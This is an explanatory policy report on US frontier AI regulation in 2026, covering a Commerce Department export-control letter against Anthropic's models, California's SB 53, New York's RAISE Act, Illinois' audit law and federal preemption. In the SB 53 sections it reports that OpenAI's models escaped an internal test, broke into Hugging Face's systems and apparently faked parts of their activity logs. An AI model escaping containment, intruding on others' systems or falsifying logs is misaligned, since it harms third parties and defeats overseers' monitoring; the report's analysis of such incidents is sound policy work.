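In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One of the sources expected every future staged release to need explicit government approval of its partners. A White House official denied this in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying that the government gives no approvals and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

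There is little evidence that officials have delayed the general release of later models. The government's emails naming cleared partners support what CNBC's sources said about the choice of partners, but neither the emails nor Google's early sharing of 3.5 Flash Cyber shows such a delay. Is-informed letters are private, so outsiders would learn of a new one only if the company announced it, someone leaked it or a product suddenly disappeared.

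### Whether this is licensing in fact

Transformer had concluded by 13 June that a developer now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress later made the fullest version of this argument, conceding that no single act created a licensing system and basing its case on the combined effect of several. The June order set up a voluntary review. Ten days later, the government showed what could happen to a company that declined a request. After watching this, OpenAI accepted limits it disliked and waited for officials to agree before launching. Officials now influence who gets a model early and when the public gets it, which is most of what a licensing authority decides.

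People who dislike regulation reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats GPT-5.6 as the test of whether the June letter set policy for the industry or targeted one company.

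The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, on which Lutnick did not rely. His letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, although it removed the reassurance that developers had taken from that wording.

A defender of the administration could reply that two episodes do not amount to a licensing system, which would cover every company in a class and require each to seek permission before acting. Commerce acted once, on a specific report, and withdrew 18 days later. Rozenshtein noted reports that the department had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. OpenAI could have refused, and a 13-day preview is a normal way to launch a risky product. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also favours a modest reading, in which officials with a contested safety concern used the wrong instrument because it was the only one available.

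The reply is right that no rule obliges a developer to ask permission, but it is weaker on how companies now have to behave. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors must consider the risk that the government will switch off its models again. A developer in that position will want officials' agreement before a launch anyway. The arrangement therefore works much like a licence for the few American companies with leading closed models.

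Anthropic wrote in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the letter met none of those conditions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models in an essay published days before the letter arrived, and had asked for protection against political favouritism.

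### Whether the letter was lawful

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented use of export law because it controlled the mere use of a model. The fullest legal analysis is Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June.

Lutnick cited a military-intelligence regulation that covers particular uses by users from a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter, however, covered every foreign national and identified no military-intelligence use, so Anthropic needed the same licence to serve a Canadian hospital as a Chinese intelligence agency. Lutnick also cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether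 his department had followed the interagency and public notice procedure that goes with that section. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

A more basic problem is whether a chatbot's user receives an export at all. Within the United States, a deemed export occurs only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user gets answers without seeing the weights or the code.

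Commerce could answer that access leads to theft through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected from a better one. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of this. *Harvard Law Review* responds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it could justify limits on suspicious heavy users far more easily than a ban on every foreigner. Nor was distillation the danger that had alarmed officials in June.

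Rozenshtein's theory of outputs avoids the difficulty, because a model clearly releases its answers to the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models as the controlled items and did not mention any category of answers. Commerce would have a stronger legal case with a narrower letter, such as one restricting foreign access to the weights or to answers that give detailed help with weapons.

The major questions doctrine makes a broad reading of export control law riskier. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the emergency powers act. Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* reports that the justices wrote seven opinions and disagreed about the doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. An analysis in Lawfare lists civilian export controls among the powers that Justice Neil Gorsuch's reasoning could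 put at risk. He asks whether the president would have some constitutional authority over the subject without the statute. Keeping weapons technology from foreign armies is close to the president's own powers, but withdrawing a commercial product from hundreds of millions of people, many of them Americans, is much further from them.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system for approving models would need a new statute. An analysis in Just Security expected courts to block any mandatory permit scheme without one.

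The First Amendment is a separate limit. Courts seldom allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that made him get an export licence before publishing his encryption software. A district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the form that machines run, and its decision is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, but probably not model weights. They expect courts to accept licensing if it has proper procedural safeguards, which Lutnick's letter lacked. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, likewise recommends including these safeguards in any licensing law, because the status of weights is unclear.

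Courts may never rule on these arguments, because Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but not merely that the decision was unreasonable.

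Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026) and that Fable's outputs were protected informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the judge to vacate. By imposing controls for only a few weeks at a time, the government can avoid a ruling on whether it has the power to impose them.

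### The charge of selective treatment

Commerce sent the letter during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Brennan Center noted in June that a federal judge had found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter and wrote that each day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever".

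Hegseth's remark is good evidence of hostility, but he did not sign the letter. Allies of the administration deny that the feud played a part. Officials had a specific report about Fable 5, asked for a voluntary pause first, and lifted the controls within three weeks. The request to OpenAI also suggests that they were not concerned only with Anthropic. Anthropic's harsher treatment still needs explaining, especially if, as Anthropic claims, rival models could do what the report described. Commerce could have answered the charge by publishing its evidence and its comparison with other models, as the members of Congress asked.

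The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

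The case suggests that judges may defer to the government on the security of AI models, but it did not concern export controls, so it did not decide whether the June letter was lawful. The majority's reasoning could also reach well beyond Anthropic, since every developer that runs its own closed model can change how the model behaves.

### How good a brake it is

A major advantage of export controls in addressing catastrophic risk is their speed. Commerce took a model off the market within hours, which neither Biden's reporting duty nor the federal access framework could have done. Commerce has also long sent is-informed letters to keep people from developing weapons of mass destruction, so a model that gave foreign users real help with a pathogen would be a more natural target than the one it acted against, which had a disputed weakness in its cyber safeguards.

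Export controls restrict foreigners' access, but Americans can also misuse a dangerous model. Lutnick's letter stopped Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review how they control foreign employees' access to frontier models. Once developers can check nationality reliably, the same letter would let them keep selling a dangerous model to anyone in the United States who could prove they were eligible. It would also cut off allies, whose cyber defences suffered in June when they lost access to the models, according to Axios.

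The letter also came after the public had been using the model for three days. That delay is tolerable for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw, but not for open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, controls can work only at a few remaining chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court's recent decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

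A letter like Lutnick's does not bind Chinese developers. In July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model close behind the best American ones. Sacks responded that "this is how you lose the AI race" and warned against bogging the US down in rules. A month earlier, he had defended the controls on Anthropic as a last resort.

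## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal measure has required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk or to follow what they publish. California has required both since 1 January 2026 under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. New York's similar statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

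### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and maintain a kill switch to shut a model down promptly.

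Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, according to a California State Senate press release. Wiener's second bill drew on the group's work but, as the law firm Steptoe notes, left out the kill switch and the audits.

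Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also made developers' risk assessments of internally used models confidential, where an earlier version would have made them public. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

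Industry opposition explains these cuts better than Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, because SB 53 also applies only to the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 53 therefore probably excludes specialised biological models, even dangerous ones, unlike Biden's order.

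The count includes later training as well as the original run. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. The model is covered because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, though neither stage alone would exceed the threshold. A start-up that adapts another company's open-weight model appears to fall outside the law unless its own computation exceeds the threshold.

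A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company qualifies. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

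The civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. Few firms can pay for a training run of this size on modest revenue, but a well-funded start-up could be in that position for a year or two, while its products are new and its safety staff is small.

Legislators expected these definitions to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change them. It must favor criteria that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would still have to pass any new threshold.

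### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
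- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a model does not create such a risk by repeating a chemistry textbook. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and falls in share value.

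SB 53's definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws and write malware but directed each step of an attack that did $2 billion of damage, the case would fit none of the definition's three descriptions unless the model had also escaped someone's control. SB 53 and the federal access framework partly cover each other's gaps, since the federal threshold concerns only a model's cyber ability, regardless of who directs it.

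The threshold also requires the damage to come from a single incident, so a model that defrauded a thousand companies of $2 million each, in unconnected thefts, would do $2 billion of damage without reaching it.

### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website, and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company

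- sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased weights from theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

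The document must also cover national and international standards, internal governance and the procedure for updating it. The law requires the company to describe its approach to all these subjects but lets the company choose that approach. It does not set a maximum level of risk or specify a test that a model must pass.

The framework is legally enforceable because the developer must comply with it. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own voluntary framework risked mainly bad publicity, but now California can sue it. The developer can still change the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

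A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. Every report must give the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already issue with new models.

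Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see it beforehand. They may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Models that a company keeps for itself

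A company must produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model used only by its own staff does not require one. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The federal access framework has no equivalent. The weakness of California's rule is that a developer has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, but its own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it makes them.

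Officials may share these summaries only with staff who have a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders therefore cannot judge their quality or check whether every company sends them.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 makes four kinds of event reportable:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
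- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

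Only the fourth kind can alert the state before anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the theft would not be reportable on the day it happened, because nobody would have been hurt yet.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send reports, which the office may choose to review. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must produce an annual summary without names. The individual reports are exempt from the public records law, so Californians have no right to learn which company had an incident.

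### Whistleblowers and penalties

State officials see only what companies send them, so employees may be the only people who know that a published document is wrong. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager.

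SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who happens to see a dangerous test result. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. However, these employees lack SB 53's special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This matters because the statute lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

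The whistleblower protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues must show that whistleblowing was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

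Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which rises with the severity of the violation up to $1 million. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. At the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual sales. A company that broke several duties could face several penalties. SB 53 gives the state no power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

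### Where New York differs

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one now in law. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the original text prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or over $1 billion in damage. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

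Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the whole article with a text that closely follows California's, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It dropped the ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, though New York requires the framework's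 descriptions to be "in detail".

The remaining differences mostly make New York's law the stricter of the two:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
| State office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
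| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer chooses | Quarterly, or as the office agrees |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | General, including new reporting duties |
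| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

In the codified law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets the 72-hour deadline, and its *Section 1427* (2026) sets the penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger matches California's.

New York's power to write rules may prove the most important difference between the two laws. California's legislature has to pass a new statute whenever it wants different information, whereas New York's office can require more by regulation if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. New York's statute gives examples of what the office could require, such as information after an incident and frameworks sent directly to the office. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes some of New York's provisions as a marked departure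 from California's.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.law, also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of their identity, offices, owners and contacts. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns 5% or more. Developers share the cost of running the office, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The penalty for failing to file is light, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs. Fines for a full year would total $365,000, though a company would presumably also want to avoid the publicity.

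### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit requirement partly restores what California dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

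*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as a check that companies comply with their own standards. Auditors would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

The Illinois law is not yet in force. Its whistleblower and state disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three laws that binds developers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

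### The first year of SB 53

California has no register like New York's, so there is no official list of the companies SB 53 covers or of those that have published what it requires. Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments, and the legislature found that publishing a framework had become an industry practice among major developers. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework and issued a safety report with its GPT-5.3-Codex model in early 2026. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

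Independent reviewers have given some reason for her doubt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for binding AI rules, grades nine leading AI companies twice a year. KQED reported in July that the institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 lets a company weaken or remove such a promise in its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, which nobody has to approve.

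The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "high risk" for cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

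OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI's position is that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report that accompanied the model.

The dispute depends on what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. In practice, a company that writes its own rules will usually have a plausible reading in its favour. A court could settle the meaning only if the Attorney General sued, and there is no known suit or penalty under SB 53.

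A second test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below the catastrophic level.

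The fourth kind is less clear. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, investigators from the research non-profit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique against monitoring. The state would also have had to find that this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and under SB 53 the company that has to report makes that judgement first.

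The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation of the break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report in POLITICO, adds that he is watching whether the wider industry complies with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53. Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI because he approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), acting without a frontier law, subpoenaed OpenAI over the same break-in.

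OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the state's framework "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) both connect the change of position to the break-in. A company that has already had to explain such an incident publicly loses little from a rule that would make its competitors do the same. The request still helps legislators, who can no longer assume that the whole industry will oppose a wider duty to report.

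### Disclosure without a duty to be safe

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can comply with it and still release a dangerous model. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) observes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. For example, a developer's framework could allow it to release a model that gives novices expert help with a pathogen, provided that a senior executive approved. The developer would meet its duties under the act if it published this framework, summarised the test results and obtained the approval. It might face lawsuits after a disaster, but SB 53 would not have prevented the disaster.

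Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government the means to check their claims. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so it comes from people close to both the regulated companies and the regulator. The report nonetheless calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen independent assessment and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

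*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative, free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute's acceptance of a mandate suggests that the disclosure duties, at least, have support well beyond safety campaigners.

The defence is persuasive about detailed technical standards, which could be out of date within a year, but weaker on verification. California officials receive summaries that companies write about themselves, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment. The penalty also gives companies' lawyers a reason to make commitments vague, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. Outside audits would expose broken commitments,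 but dealing with vague ones would require a minimum standard for the framework's contents.

Wiener and others now regret the loss of SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that its provisions would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said that California could by now have begun setting up mandatory audits. It is hard to know whether an annual audit would have found the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited, but an auditor with full access could have examined how the company responded to warning signs. OpenAI required METR and its partner Redwood Research to agree not to investigate this when it gave them access. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats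 and needs".

California has begun that work. Moses lists two new laws, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, whose findings would be relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm from an audited company's AI. AB 1405 sets up a register for AI auditors from 2029. In Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September, Newsom told agencies to put the audit laws into effect faster and to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory verification, auditors who work inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Most of these would probably need legislation, and an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January.

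### The burden on developers

The opposite complaint is that state rules cost too much and multiply. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna argued that the federal government was better placed to regulate.

The direct cost of SB 53 is probably small for the companies it covers. Leading developers already wrote frameworks and system cards, and the heavier duties begin only at $500 million in revenue. New York's governor and legislature removed much of the potential conflict between the two states' laws by copying California's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

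Differences between the two laws will still create some work for developers. A developer that discovers an incident will have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, so it will meet the shorter deadline for both. New York's rulemaking power could increase the differences, and other states might choose entirely different definitions.

To avoid conflicting rules within California, SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records that Newsom presented the act in September 2025 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal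 framework". The Trump administration wants a federal framework that would override much state law on AI, and whether SB 53 survives may depend on how Congress writes it.

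## Federal preemption and the bills before Congress

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces a state law. Congress can explicitly bar states from regulating a subject by statute. Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Federal regulations can also preempt state law, but only if the agency issued them under a power Congress gave it.

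An executive order can direct federal officials but not state governors. Trump can tell the Justice Department to sue California, but a judge could strike down SB 53 only if it violated the Constitution or conflicted with a valid federal law. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety, and the federal access framework is voluntary, so there is very little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with.

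Congress may regulate companies and displace state rules for them, but under the anti-commandeering doctrine it may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. A ban on state AI laws that puts no federal rule for companies in their place is the kind of statute most open to this objection.

A federal statute can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if that requirement were a floor, but would have to accept 15 days if it were a ceiling.

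### The moratorium that the Senate struck

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that promote AI. Congress would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

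Supporters also tried an indirect version, offering states federal money if they gave up regulating AI. In the autumn, House Republican leaders proposed adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then tried to reach the same goal with his existing powers. Executive Order 14365 told officials to look for ways to challenge state laws or make them expensive to keep, as Morrison Foerster explained when Trump signed it. The order did not declare any state law void.

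The Attorney General was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that these laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly restrict trade between states. That argument is difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

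The order also mentions laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This objection is probably the more serious threat to SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. California could argue that test results and security procedures are more like the factual disclosures that governments routinely require from companies.

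The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy and refer them to the task force. It named only Colorado's law as an example. Being on the list has no legal effect by itself.

The Commerce Department was to withhold broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to federal money if they relate to the purpose of the programme and are not coercive. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition served road safety. In 2012 it refused to let Congress threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding. Courts generally hold the executive to the same limits when it adds its own conditions,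 and a condition about frontier AI laws has little to do with the purpose of broadband grants. Appeals courts split over a similar case in Trump's first term, when he withheld police grants from cities that did not cooperate on immigration.

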